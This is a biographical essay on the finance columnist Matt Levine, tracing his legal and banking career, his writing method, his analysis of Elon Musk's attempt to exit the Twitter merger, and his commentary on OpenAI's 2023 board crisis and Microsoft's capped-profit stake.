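# Matt Levine: corporate lawyer, Goldman Sachs banker and author of Money Stuff, and his writing on AI companies

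## Classics, law and investment banking, 1996 to 2011

Matt Levine is an American columnist for Bloomberg Opinion and the author of Money Stuff, a weekday email newsletter about finance and corporate law. He studied classics and then law, clerked for a federal judge, drafted merger agreements at the New York law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, and structured derivatives at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In 2011 he left banking to write. By the summer of 2025 his newsletter had about 500,000 readers, according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny*.

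None of that career involved machine learning. People who follow AI read Levine because AI labs are also companies, with boards, investors and contracts, and some of those arrangements are very odd. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, developed with a nonprofit parent controlling a for-profit subsidiary. In November's *Matt Levine* (2026), a magazine interview held in July 2025, he said this setup almost guaranteed friction. When the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, Levine was more interested in how the structure had caused the trouble than in who disliked whom.

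The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has asked why other industries, such as oil refining or container shipping, have no Matt Levine, and gloomily concluded that such writers are born, not made. That may be partly true, but Levine himself gives much more credit to his jobs, including some fairly tedious parts of them.

### Greek, Latin and a lottery winner

Levine arrived at Harvard in 1996 and signed up for introductory mathematics and literature, which he found too broad. The next semester he took an intensive Greek class that met every day at nine in the morning, and he stayed with classics, which combined what he had wanted from both subjects. Beginners in an ancient language memorise noun endings and take verbs apart, which he told Harvard Magazine is almost mathematical, and later they read poetry. In January 2024, on the money manager Barry Ritholtz's podcast Masters in Business, he acknowledged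 that he had also won a prize for the highest grade average.

In a 2021 conversation for CAFE, Levine told the former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara that a lawyer needs only about ten Latin terms, and that the useful part of studying classics was the practice of sitting down with a complicated text and parsing it. He had made a similar point a few years earlier to the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Matt Levine Live at Bloomberg HQ*. Law students and classics students both parse texts all day, he said, but law students do it mostly in English, and even a nineteenth-century court decision is easier to read than Thucydides. He also liked feeling in direct contact with people who lived two thousand years ago. He admired the Roman poet Horace for keeping an amused distance from the passions he described, and told Cowen that he tries to do the same in his own columns.

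After graduating in 2000, he taught Latin for a year at Wellesley High School in Massachusetts. He recalled in The Billfold's *How Dealbreaker's Matt Levine Does Money* (2012) that he earned about $20,000. He says he enjoyed teaching and was pretty bad at it. The introduction to *Matt Levine on Money & Stuff* (2024), an episode of Ritholtz's podcast Masters in Business, mistakenly describes him as having taught Greek, but Levine told Bharara that he began as a Latin teacher.

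He entered Yale Law School in 2001 thinking he might become a law professor. While there he was admitted to doctoral programmes in classics but turned them down. He did not become an academic in either field, partly because he could not write papers on time; he told Cowen that he handed in his last law school paper two weeks after graduation. The other reason was that he came to love contract law, which he found intellectually satisfying and fun. That made him curious about corporations, and he started applying for jobs in mergers and acquisitions (M&A), the buying, selling and combining of companies.

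He did finish one short piece of legal scholarship, which already shows how he reads a transaction. *Lottery Winnings as Capital Gains* (Levine, 2004), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, discusses the case of J. Michael Maginnis, who won $9 million in the Oregon lottery in 1991, payable in yearly instalments. Five years later Maginnis sold his fifteen remaining payments of $450,000 each to a finance company for $3.95 million. US law taxes wages and gambling winnings as ordinary income, and taxes capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, at a much lower rate. Some years after the sale, Maginnis claimed that he had sold an asset and asked for about $305,000 of his tax back. The tax authority paid him, then changed its mind and sued to recover the money. It won, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision.

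The judges relied on a doctrine under which a lump sum counts as ordinary income if it merely replaces ordinary income that the seller would have received later. But that describes every asset. An office building is worth the present value of its future rents, which are ordinary income, yet the building is a capital asset. Taken literally, the doctrine would abolish capital gains. To limit it, the Ninth Circuit asked whether Maginnis had invested any capital to get his lottery right, and whether the sale reflected an increase in an asset's value above its cost.

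Levine thought the result was obviously correct but both questions were bad. People who inherit shares have invested nothing, yet they get capital gains treatment when they sell. If someone else's investment counts, Oregon had made one, since a state that owes a lottery prize has to set aside money or buy an annuity to fund it. The size of a rise in value also does not determine what kind of gain it is. If Maginnis had bought a municipal bond for almost nothing and sold it, his large profit would all have been capital gain.

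Levine proposed looking instead at how Maginnis got the right in the first place, which was by gambling. In theory the government could have taxed the full value of the prize on the day he won, just as it would tax somebody who won shares. It held off only because a stream of lottery payments is hard to value and hard to sell. When Maginnis did sell, the postponed tax on his gambling winnings came due. Levine added in a footnote that if the right had been worth $3 million on the day of the win and falling interest rates had raised its value to $3.5 million by the day of the sale, Maginnis should have had $3 million of gambling income and $500,000 of capital gain. He found this satisfying as theory but suspected that no court would accept it.

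When the comment appeared in October 2004, Levine was a law clerk at the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in Philadelphia, where clerks research cases and help judges prepare opinions. He held the post from August 2004 to August 2005, according to a copy of his LinkedIn page in LittleSis' *Matt Levine*. His only description of the work there is that for a short period he understood AEDPA, a 1996 statute that limits appeals by prisoners. Six months after he left, the same court decided a lottery case about a couple who had turned a one-dollar ticket into $9.6 million. Circuit Judge Ambro (2006), in *Lattera v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, quoted Levine's line about the doctrine swallowing capital gains and used several of his objections to the Ninth Circuit's test. The court still ruled against the couple, and it took the factors in its own test from a different student's comment,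 by Thomas Sinclair, so Levine's criticism influenced the opinion more than his proposed solution did.

### Merger agreements at Wachtell Lipton

Levine had picked Wachtell because it put its summer students to work. Law students in the United States usually spend the summer before their final year at a firm, and Levine told Masters in Business that most firms take them out to fancy lunches, so they leave without knowing what a law firm is. He started at Wachtell full time in October 2005, near the top of a merger boom.

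Mergers of public companies follow a fairly fixed order, which Levine (2025) describes in *You Can’t Forget About a Merger*. Executives of the buyer and the target negotiate a deal, both boards approve it, and the companies sign and announce a merger agreement. The target's shareholders then vote on whether to accept. The buyer's shareholders usually get no vote.

A merger agreement is a contract that commits the buyer and the target to completing the deal on stated terms. Months can pass between signing and closing, and the market may fall or the buyer may change its mind, so most of the agreement deals with what happens if somebody wants out. Typically, the buyer can walk away if something terrible happens to the target's business, but there are exceptions, such as a recession that hits the whole industry, and exceptions to those exceptions. The position of a comma can determine which list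 a disaster belongs on, and therefore who loses the money. A junior lawyer writes a draft, the other side's lawyers send it back covered in changes, and the two teams argue, all of which Levine loved. In a 2022 column, excerpted on the blog Observational Epidemiology as *Matt Levine on the culture of lawyers* (2022), he described part of a deal lawyer's job as imagining how the other side might betray the client and writing protections against it.

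He also sat in on board meetings, where the governing idea is fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors to act for those they serve and not for themselves. Directors of an ordinary company serve its shareholders, while directors of a nonprofit serve its mission, a difference that matters a great deal at OpenAI. When a board in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, decides to sell the company for cash, the duty requires directors to seek the best price they can reasonably get. If they sell cheaply to a friend, shareholders can sue.

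That duty helps explain a story Levine likes to tell. Wachtell had two groups of bidders for the same company in conference rooms on different floors. One group would announce its final offer and ask the lawyers not to shop it to the other. The lawyers would say they were going to the bathroom, then go and shop the offer to the other group. Levine had read *Barbarians at the Gate*, the classic account of a 1980s takeover fight, as a teenager, and he found some of the same drama at Wachtell, between long stretches of marking up drafts.

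As a young lawyer, Levine helped with the sale of the company that was building American Dream, a giant shopping mall in New Jersey. In March 2025 he wrote a column about the finished mall, which its lawyers described as not yet in operation even though it had drawn some five million visitors the year before. That argument matters, according to Harvard Magazine's account of the column, because investors in a project often get paid only once it is up and running. A reader trained on merger agreements looks first at which condition triggers the payment and who decides whether it has been met.

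Levine wanted better hours than he had at Wachtell. A former colleague there who had moved to Goldman Sachs called to offer him a job. Levine asked if it was better than the one he had, and the colleague said it was a little better. Levine had him describe a typical week before agreeing. He likes to say that he is the only person who ever went to Goldman for the hours, but he told CAFE that he also had a second motive. M&A lawyers in 2007 generally felt that the real goal was to end up "in finance", and he went along with this without quite knowing what it meant.

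### The derivatives desk at Goldman Sachs

In July 2007 Levine joined a small group that sold equity derivatives to companies. An equity derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of a company's shares. The simplest is a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Banks routinely sell these contracts to investors, but Levine's clients were companies that wanted to raise money or buy back their own stock on good terms. The desk looked for contracts that produced the economic result the company wanted and complied with tax law, accounting standards and securities regulation. Levine told Masters in Business that everyone on the desk was a good lawyer, including the people who had never been to law school.

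His speciality was the convertible bond, a bond that its holder may exchange for a fixed number of the issuer's shares. Some invented numbers show how it works. A company whose shares trade at $40 borrows $1,000 for five years by selling a bond that the holder can convert into 20 shares. Dividing $1,000 by 20 gives a conversion price of $50. If the shares still stand at $40 when the bond falls due, 20 of them are worth $800, so the holder takes the $1,000 in cash. If the shares have climbed to $70, the 20 shares are worth $1,400, and the holder converts and comes out $400 ahead. For any final share price S, provided the company can pay its debts, the holder ends up with

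max($1,000, 20 × S) = $1,000 + 20 × max(S − $50, 0)

which is an ordinary bond plus 20 call options at $50.

Investors accept a lower interest rate in return for those options. Suppose the company pays 2 percent instead of the 6 percent a plain bond would have cost. It saves $40 a year, or $200 over the five years. If the shares are at $40 at the end, the company keeps that saving and gives up nothing. If they are at $70, it has given up $400 of value to save $200, and a plain bond would have been cheaper. But raising the $1,000 by selling stock at the start would have cost even more, because the company would have issued 25 shares at $40 that are now worth $1,750. Whether the convertible was a good idea depends on what the company would otherwise have done and on the future share price, which nobody knows when the bond is issued.

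The tax benefit comes from a second layer that banks commonly add. The company buys 20 call options on its own shares from the bank, also at $50, for, say, $170. If the shares reach $70, the bank owes the company $400, the same amount the company owes the bondholders. At the same time, the company sells the bank 20 call options at a much higher price, perhaps $80, and collects $50 for them. The net cost is $120, and the conversion price effectively rises from $50 to $80. Under US tax rules, the company can deduct the whole $170 as though it were interest on the bond, but it is not taxed on the $50 it receives for options on its own stock, so it deducts $50 more than it spent on a net basis.

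Levine has said that his lottery comment had nothing to do with anything he did for the next seven years. He is right about the subject matter, but otherwise that seems too modest. In the comment he asked what a stream of payments really is and how it should therefore be taxed, and a desk like this one made its money from questions of that kind.

He also learned that the two sides of a trade can want quite different things from it. He told Conversations with Tyler that the explanation he gave a client's finance chief was true, but often wasn't the bank's own reason for doing the trade. The bank and the client wanted different exposures or payoffs, and the contract could serve both without either necessarily betting against the other. The public documents did not always reveal these motives. It took him about two years on the desk to see why some of its products existed, and he told CAFE that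 outside lawyers who documented these trades every day knew the mechanics very well but did not always understand their purpose.

Levine was on holiday in the Napa Valley in September 2008 when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and he remembers walking around amazed that other people were behaving normally. His desk kept a spreadsheet of every convertible bond that any bank brought to market. The entries stop that month and resume around March 2009, with only a few at first. For six months the desk did no deals and brought in no revenue, but he still went to the office every day and stayed until the usual time. He says he has no idea what he did there, apart from walking around panicking. Goldman went through several rounds of layoffs and kept him. It made him a vice president, a middling rank at an investment bank, in January 2009, but it took years for him to earn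 what he would have made at Wachtell.

As Levine was promoted, his work shifted from building spreadsheets, structures and contract terms to flying out to see corporate treasurers, updating them on the markets and trying to sell them something. A senior colleague, waiting with him for a flight in Minneapolis, once asked why he had left the learned profession of the law "to become a traveling money salesman", and Levine told The Billfold that he had never heard a better description of banking. Clients usually said no, but when one said yes, the fee was a few million dollars. He disliked flying and was bad at small talk, and each time he gave a market update he felt that he knew less about what would happen next.

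Levine says he was worst at client meetings, but he thinks they taught him to do what he does now. Inside the bank he could talk in jargon with quantitative analysts and tax specialists. Then he would fly to somewhere like Nebraska and have to explain the trade to a chief financial officer in three sentences, so he looked for the simplest version that was still true. He told November that if he could not isolate the basic economic idea, the deal did not happen.

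Levine's technical knowledge also remained somewhat useful. When small investors sent the shares of the video game retailer GameStop soaring in January 2021, television presenters wanted to know about options gamma, in this case the way dealers who have sold call options buy more stock as its price rises. Levine had worked with this for years. In an interview on the podcast *Policy Punchline* that June, he said the evidence suggested that such buying had not moved the price very much. He also worried that his expertise came partly from banks and would give him less of an edge if finance moved elsewhere. He was thinking of cryptocurrency. His background helps him write about an AI company's share issues and contracts, but is much less help in judging what its models can do.

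By 2011 he wanted to stop being a banker and had saved enough to take a risk. In an email interview for *Bloomberg's Matt Levine talks on being a finance columnist* (2014), he recalled consoling himself over lost deals by thinking that derivatives were stupid and that his real calling was to be a writer, though nobody knew it yet. He tried to resign without a plan, but his boss persuaded him to stay and take some time to think. A few weeks later he resigned again, this time with a job at the Wall Street blog Dealbreaker. Goldman had him escorted out the same day. His contract barred him from working anywhere else for two months, so Goldman paid him a banker's salary to stay at home, which he highly recommends. He lists this period on LinkedIn as a separate position.

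## From Dealbreaker to Money Stuff: how Levine writes about companies

Levine had never kept a blog when he applied to Dealbreaker. He told Masters in Business that he gave the move little thought and had only a vague desire to be a writer. His girlfriend, now his wife, suggested that he try writing in the evenings before giving up his salary, but he felt he had to commit fully. Harvard Magazine dates the job from May 2011 and other accounts date it from July, probably because he had two months of paid leave. The job paid far less than banking, and Dealbreaker's commenters tended to bully bad writers until they quit.

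Those commenters mostly worked in finance, so he could use a term like EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) without spelling it out. He describes the site as an "art project" that he shared with its editor, Bess Levin, whose mix of jokes and analysis he imitated at first. He later dropped many of the jokes, but he still takes a story that someone else has reported, explains the background in plain words and gives his own interpretation. He also kept the flat headlines ("Deutsche Bank Did Some Accounting Stuff") and the footnotes. Some footnotes are jokes. In others he admits that a sentence in the main text is not quite right and explains why, so beginners can skip the correction and specialists have less to object to.

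His best-known piece from this period is about the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose huge bets on credit derivatives lost the bank billions of dollars in 2012. The Columbia Journalism Review picked it for *Best Business Writing 2013*. Roush (2013) mentioned the honour in *Bloomberg View hires Dealbreaker columnist* on 4 September 2013, when Bloomberg's opinion site announced that Levine was joining.

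### From link roundup to newsletter

At Bloomberg, Levine was supposed to blog a couple of times a day and post a roundup of links each morning, but the paragraphs about the links kept getting longer. He was a fan of Today in Tabs, Rusty Foster's email newsletter about the media, and around February 2015 he started sending his roundup out by email too, without any market research. He and his editor, Tim O'Brien, each think the other came up with the name Money Stuff. Over time he put more of his work into the email, until he stopped writing separate posts. He had not realised how much difference it would make to arrive in people's inboxes every day under his own name.

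Emily Flitter of the New York Times reported 150,000 subscribers in October 2020. Roush (2020), summarizing Flitter's profile in *Levine*, says he got up at five in the morning and wrote as many as 5,000 words a day. Masters in Business put the audience at over 300,000 in January 2024, and Harvard Magazine put it at 500,000 a year and a half later. Many of the newer readers work in technology, and some have told him that they don't much care about finance but like the almost algorithmic way he explains it. Readers also send him material. After he wrote about a trading mistake that had pushed Finnish electricity prices below zero, people who had lived through negative prices sent him their own stories.

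Because Money Stuff is a daily email, Levine cannot explain what a blockchain is every time he wants to joke about a hacked crypto exchange. In October 2022 he filled a whole issue of Bloomberg Businessweek with "The Crypto Story", a 40,000-word guide that builds up from the simplest ideas to the whole industry. The model was "What Is Code?", a single-article issue by the programmer Paul Ford. Levine wanted to call his "What Was Crypto?", but he and his editor decided that was too mean. He has regretted the title since the crypto exchange FTX collapsed about two weeks after publication.

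In 2024 he added a weekly podcast, also called *Money Stuff*, with the Bloomberg journalist Katie Greifeld. He was still writing the newsletter in May 2026, when he published *Predicting Is the New Public Market* (Levine, 2026), a column on prediction markets that begins with the securities laws of the 1930s. The podcast's episode list runs to mid-October, with guest hosts filling in for Greifeld.

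### A principle, a model and an argument

Levine used to begin with a news item and generalise from it. He told November that he now tends to begin with the general principle, then write "Anyway" and quote the news. He admires mathematics textbooks because they start with very simple premises and build towards frightening abstractions. He also repeats himself on purpose. Levine (2026) opened *Insider Trading on War* with "Insider trading, I often say around here, is not about fairness", then explained that the offence is using information that belongs to somebody else. Regular readers already know the rule and can go straight to the new case.

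After stating the principle, Levine usually gives a simple model. In *Prediction Market Structured Notes* (April 2026), he sets out a trade in numbered steps. You give him $100. He spends $96.90 on a US Treasury bill that will pay $100 the following February, and $2 on twenty contracts that pay off if the Los Angeles Rams win the Super Bowl. Such contracts normally pay $1 each, so you get $100 if the Rams lose and $120 if they win. Whoever arranged the trade keeps the remaining $1.10. Like the convertible bonds Levine used to sell, the trade combines a bond with a cheap bet, but the bet is on a football team instead of a share price.

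Levine often follows a general lesson with a made-up conversation. His March 2025 column on the American Dream mall briefly explains why companies put off paying their investors, then imagines an investor asking for its cut of a project. The company replies that the project is technically not operating. When the investor points out that it is selling things and making money, the company refers it to the fine print and ends with "nyah nyah nyah nyah nyah". The reader can follow this exchange before learning about the mall, where tenants had leased nearly all the shops and Levine had taken his three children to the water park.

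The exchange is unrealistic, but it explains why sensible lawyers would make such a silly argument. If payment depends on full operation, the owner does better by never quite reaching it. The dialogue does not settle who is right, which depends on how the contract defines operation. It also has only two characters, while the mall owed money to many people. Commercial Observer's *American Dream Mall’s Long Nightmare Appears Over* reported that the owner was supposed to pay thirteen nearby towns between $1.15 million and $1.65 million a year in the first years after opening, and that the towns had received nothing. Levine and Greifeld discussed the mall again two days after the column, in a Bloomberg podcast episode titled *American Dream* (2025).

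### Elon Musk tries to leave a merger

Levine used the method at greatest length in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter and then tried to back out. Levine had seldom written about merger disputes before, because most people find them boring, but Musk's dispute with Twitter was front-page news.

On 12 April, in *Will Elon Musk Buy More Twitter?*, Levine called a takeover unlikely. Two days later Musk, who already owned more than 9 percent of the company, publicly offered $54.20 a share for the rest. In *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy Twitter*, Levine put the odds that Musk was kidding at about even. Musk had pretended in 2018 that he was taking his car company Tesla private, for which he paid a $20 million fine and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla's board. Levine imagined Twitter's bankers asking Musk's bankers where the financing was, and opening a can full of fake snakes. But he also calculated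 that Musk could afford Twitter if he was serious. Musk needed about $40 billion and owned Tesla shares worth about $170 billion. He had pledged roughly half of them for loans, and selling the other half would have raised about $60 billion after tax.

Musk signed a merger agreement on 25 April. The stock market fell, and on 8 July his lawyers sent Twitter a letter calling off the deal. In *Elon's Out* (2022), Levine decided that his first guess might have been right, and that Musk had just been more committed to the joke than he expected. He then worked through the letter's arguments against the contract with obvious exasperation.

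Musk's main complaint was that Twitter had too many bots, or fake accounts. Twitter had told regulators that fewer than 5 percent of its daily users were fake, and it had promised Musk in the agreement that its filings were accurate. But he could back out of the deal over such a false statement only if it had a "material adverse effect" on the company. Levine told Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots that Delaware judges had found such an effect about once, and that their rule of thumb is a lasting fall in income of 40 to 50 percent. Musk had offered no evidence of anything close to that.

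Musk had a better argument about information. Between signing and closing, Twitter had to give him what he reasonably asked for, and breaking that promise can end a deal even if the business has suffered no catastrophe. A buyer can therefore keep asking for more until the company refuses. Levine had described the tactic on 6 June, in a passage that Platformer's *Elon bails on Twitter* later quoted, suggesting that Musk could ask for every user's phone number, and then for whatever they had all been thinking about last Thursday. But Twitter owed Musk information only for purposes related to completing the merger, and he plainly wanted it to escape the deal. His lawyers' last argument was that Twitter had fired two senior employees and so was not running its business as usual. Levine thought that would fail too, but he could not understand why Twitter hadn't just emailed Musk first, since Musk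 would obviously have said yes.

Musk had no general right to pay a $1 billion breakup fee and leave, though many people believed he did. The fee was payable only in certain circumstances. If he broke the contract, Twitter could collect at most $1 billion in damages, but it could also seek specific performance, a court order to do what he had promised. Here that meant putting up the money and buying the company.

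Levine used a simple model to think about how much this mattered. In *The Price of Not Buying Twitter* (2022) he assumed, purely as a placeholder, that Twitter would trade at $25 a share without Musk. Twitter told its shareholders that it had about 765 million shares outstanding, so losing the deal would cost

($54.20 − $25) × 765 million ≈ $22 billion

or about $20 billion leaving out Musk's own stake. A $1 billion fee comes to about $1.31 a share. Twitter's shares had closed at $36.81 on the day of the letter. If shareholders were going to end up with either $54.20 or $26.31, that price implies a chance of a little under 40 percent that Musk would have to buy. This is crude, since the two sides could have settled somewhere in between, but investors were evidently much less confident than the commentators, almost all of whom, Coffee (2022) wrote in *Twitter v. Musk*, thought Twitter had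 the considerably stronger case.

The financing was one reason for doubt. Musk had committed $33.5 billion of equity, and banks had promised another $13 billion in loans. A court could order him to close only if the loans were available, so he might try to wreck the loans, say that the condition had failed, and pay the $1 billion. *Prevention Doctrine* (Jenkins, 2022) pointed to a Delaware case from the year before in which a private equity buyer had the same kind of clause. Kathaleen McCormick, the judge who also got the Twitter case, ruled that a buyer who causes a condition to fail cannot use the failure as an excuse, and ordered the private equity buyer to close.

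Experts still disagreed about whether a judge would force anyone to buy a $44 billion company. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reported that Heaton and Henderson found it hard to imagine, while the law professor Stephen Bainbridge thought such orders were more common than they believed. Levine thought Twitter had good odds but disliked the likely result, because an angry Musk would then be running a website that Levine used all day. He told Odd Lots that if he were the judge, he would tell both sides that he was going to order the purchase and then urge them to settle, because Musk would pay enough to settle only if he was sure he would otherwise have to buy the company. Twitter's lawyers came from Wachtell, where Levine had learned to read these contracts. Russell McVeagh, a New Zealand law firm, noted that the lawyers could call on a former head of the Delaware court.

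In early October Musk gave in and agreed to pay the full price. Twitter still objected that this might not be fast enough. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, McCormick (2022) paused the case until 5 p.m. on 28 October and told the parties to email that evening for a trial date if the deal had not closed. The deal closed in time, and at the end of the month Levine wrote in *Elon Musk Is Busy With Twitter* that Twitter had been entirely right.

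Levine told Masters in Business that Musk had tested every pressure point in a merger agreement and that the agreement held up. That is a fair reading, though the threat of an order was enough, and McCormick never had to rule on specific performance. Nobody has settled whether Musk was joking in April, but it made no difference to what he paid.

### What he leaves to other people

Levine told November that he is not one of the Bloomberg reporters who investigate fraud and break news. He also tends not to advocate for any particular system, and jokes that he is an opinion columnist without opinions. He usually concludes that something is interesting. This attracts an odd mix of readers, from bankers to socialists who want to know how finance works before they criticise it. But he is less neutral than he makes out. He called Musk's story about the bots absurd, at length and with many exclamation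 marks. He is more reluctant to say what the rules ought to be, so readers often have to decide for themselves whether a legal arrangement is also a good one.

He also says that he notices structure before personality. This helped him with Twitter, where Musk's moods mattered less than a contract that a court was ready to enforce, but it served him badly with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who had appeared with him on Odd Lots before the collapse. Levine thought FTX was a well-run exchange with an interesting idea about margin, the collateral that traders post against their losses. On older exchanges, people decide when to demand more collateral and sometimes lose their nerve. The London Metal Exchange had stopped trading for a week because one large trader could not pay. FTX planned to run the whole process by computer, at any hour, and close out anyone who fell below the limit.

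Levine saw the appeal of FTX's automatic rules and some obvious risks, but those risks did not bring FTX down. Bankman-Fried had exempted his own hedge fund, Alameda, from the rules, and it ran up enormous losses and lost customers' money. When asked about this now, Levine says roughly that he has no story that makes him look good. He had been asking whether the system was a good idea, when someone needed to find out whether Bankman-Fried was applying it to his own fund.

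## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the division of its profits

A year after FTX collapsed, Levine had another corporate crisis to write about, at OpenAI, and corporate structure explained much more of this one. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, for the benefit of humanity. Computing power cost more than donors gave, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, investors' returns had a cap, and any profit above the caps belonged to the charity. Microsoft invested $13 billion without getting a board seat. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing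 about a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023). Over the weekend Nadella offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter of protest, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported, and on Tuesday night Altman got his job back, with a mostly new board.

### Who controlled OpenAI

Levine's column of Monday 20 November, *Who Controls OpenAI?*, came out while Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. On paper, the board controlled the charity, and the charity controlled everything else. Levine's diagram showed this at a glance, according to the investment adviser Doug Kinsey in CSQ's *The Curious Case of OpenAI*. Kinsey had turned down a chance to invest a few months earlier because of this structure. The subsidiary's operating agreement, quoted in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s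 Gain*, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and included a warning that there might never be one.

To show how far these documents went, Levine imagined an ending in which the board wins. The programmer Simon Willison copied it onto his blog and dated it to the same Monday (Willison, 2023). In Levine's ending, the investors wail and gnash their teeth, but they agreed to the terms and have no legal recourse. The board writes them a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity. Its superintelligence then solves everyone's problems, nobody needs Microsoft products, and capitalism ends.

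Legally, this is fairly accurate. An investor with a capped return resembles a bondholder, who has no further claim on a company once it has paid in full. But OpenAI had no profits from which to pay its investors, and it relied on Microsoft for cash and computers. The investors had no governance rights, Levine wrote, "But they have the money". In *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, Aspan (2023) quoted that line and his next point, that the board could go on controlling the legal entities forever, but to no purpose if everyone left to work for Altman at Microsoft. Microsoft also held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, including the source code and the trained models, so if it had hired the staff as well, it could have continued their work almost without interruption.

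Altman's return the next night confirmed Levine's view. In June, Altman had told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that this was important. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

Aspan took the episode as proof that the side with the money usually wins. The Columbia law professor Katharina Pistor (2023) went further, writing in *In AI, capital wins again* that a small nonprofit with a few well-meaning directors never stood a chance. Both accounts leave out the employees' role. Microsoft could not vote the directors out, and on Levine's reading it could not successfully sue them either. But it could offer every employee a job, which made their threat to leave believable. If most of the researchers had stayed, the board might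 have held on for some time, though it would still have needed a company to supply computing power.

### A mission that might require closing the company

The next day, in a section headed *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, Levine left the investors out and considered OpenAI as a charity having trouble with its staff. Employees often care more about a charity's mission than its directors do, because they work on it all day while the directors attend occasional meetings. But employees also have rent to pay. A charity that feeds the homeless has to decide whether to spend its next dollar on food or higher salaries, and it has a board partly because the staff may not be the best people to decide.

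OpenAI was supposed to build AGI only if it could do so safely. Levine pointed out that this made hiring difficult, because the people most likely to build AGI first tend to be enthusiastic about AI rather than frightened of it. So the board has to hire the enthusiasts and supervise them. If they build something unsafe, the directors have to delete the code and "burn down the building", since the people who wrote the code are unlikely to do it.

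In their letter, the staff complained that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine responded, "Yes!" He argued that the directors might have the facts wrong, but that their duty could require them to destroy the business. He guessed that the staff had the facts right, because they understood the technology and most of the directors who had voted against Altman were outsiders. He also doubted that destroying OpenAI would prevent a rogue AI, since competitors would "gleefully hire the staff".

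Levine was clearly right about the competitors. Microsoft had made its offer before the column appeared. The board could destroy only what OpenAI owned, and the researchers could take their knowledge elsewhere.

His bet on the staff looks weaker. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which Levine mentioned but did not count against their judgement. The nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui did, saying in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that of course they all wanted Altman back, because they all had an interest in the for-profit. OpenAI had moved the charity's original employees into the subsidiary, so few people were left to stand up for the charity. A letter from employees with that financial interest is poor evidence about whether the models were safe.

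The board had also given a different reason for the firing, which was that Altman had not been candid with it. The journalist Eric Newcomer, whom Stratechery quoted at length, had heard that some directors felt they could not oversee the company if they could not believe its chief executive. An employee who knew a lot about neural networks would not necessarily know what Altman had told the directors. Levine could describe what a board with good information ought to do, but he could not tell from the documents whether OpenAI's board was getting any. This is close to what went wrong with his view of FTX.

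People inside OpenAI also disagreed about the directors' duty. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the directors, that she had violated her duty by voting to fire Altman. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, argues that she had not, because she owed her fiduciary duty to humanity and not to shareholders. Levine would agree, but he had also suggested that a nonprofit board answers to no one, except perhaps its own conscience. That overlooks the state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Transformer's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?* explained that they could go to court if OpenAI strayed from its mission and its board did nothing. Over the next two years, the attorneys general won more concessions from OpenAI than its directors had.

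In another passage that Willison saved, from June 2024, Levine joked that OpenAI, which was founded to build AGI free of commercial pressure, now regularly "shoots out a new AI firm" founded to escape the commercial pressure there.

### How much of OpenAI did Microsoft own?

By October 2024 OpenAI wanted to become a normal for-profit company and had just raised money at a valuation of $157 billion. Microsoft's investment had grown to $13.75 billion, but what it had bought was a changing share of future profits, and OpenAI wanted to replace that with ordinary stock. Levine tried to work out how much stock in Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), starting from terms that the Wall Street Journal had reported. They formed a waterfall, a set of rules for who gets paid in what order and in what proportions:

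- Earlier investors receive the first $194 million of profit, and Microsoft receives nothing.
- Microsoft receives 75 percent of the next $17.3 billion. The earlier investors and employees share the rest.
- Microsoft then receives 49 percent, employees 41 percent, other investors 8 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent, until Microsoft reaches its cap.
- The nonprofit receives everything after that.

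Levine did not know the cap. Some early investors could make 100 times their money, so that, in an example from Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. The same multiple would have let Microsoft collect almost $1.4 trillion, which seemed too high. Levine assumed ten times instead, or $137.5 billion, and stressed that this was only an illustration. The rest is arithmetic. Microsoft gets about $13 billion from the 75 percent level, so it needs another $124.5 billion from the 49 percent level:

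$124.5 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $254.1 billion

Adding the $17.5 billion of profit in the first two levels gives about $272 billion. Once OpenAI has made that much in total, Microsoft has hit its cap. Its percentage depends heavily on where the profits stop:

| OpenAI's total profit | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 0% |
| $1 billion | $600 million | 60% |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% |
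| $20 billion | $14.2 billion | 71% |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% |
| $272 billion | $137.5 billion | about 51% |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% |

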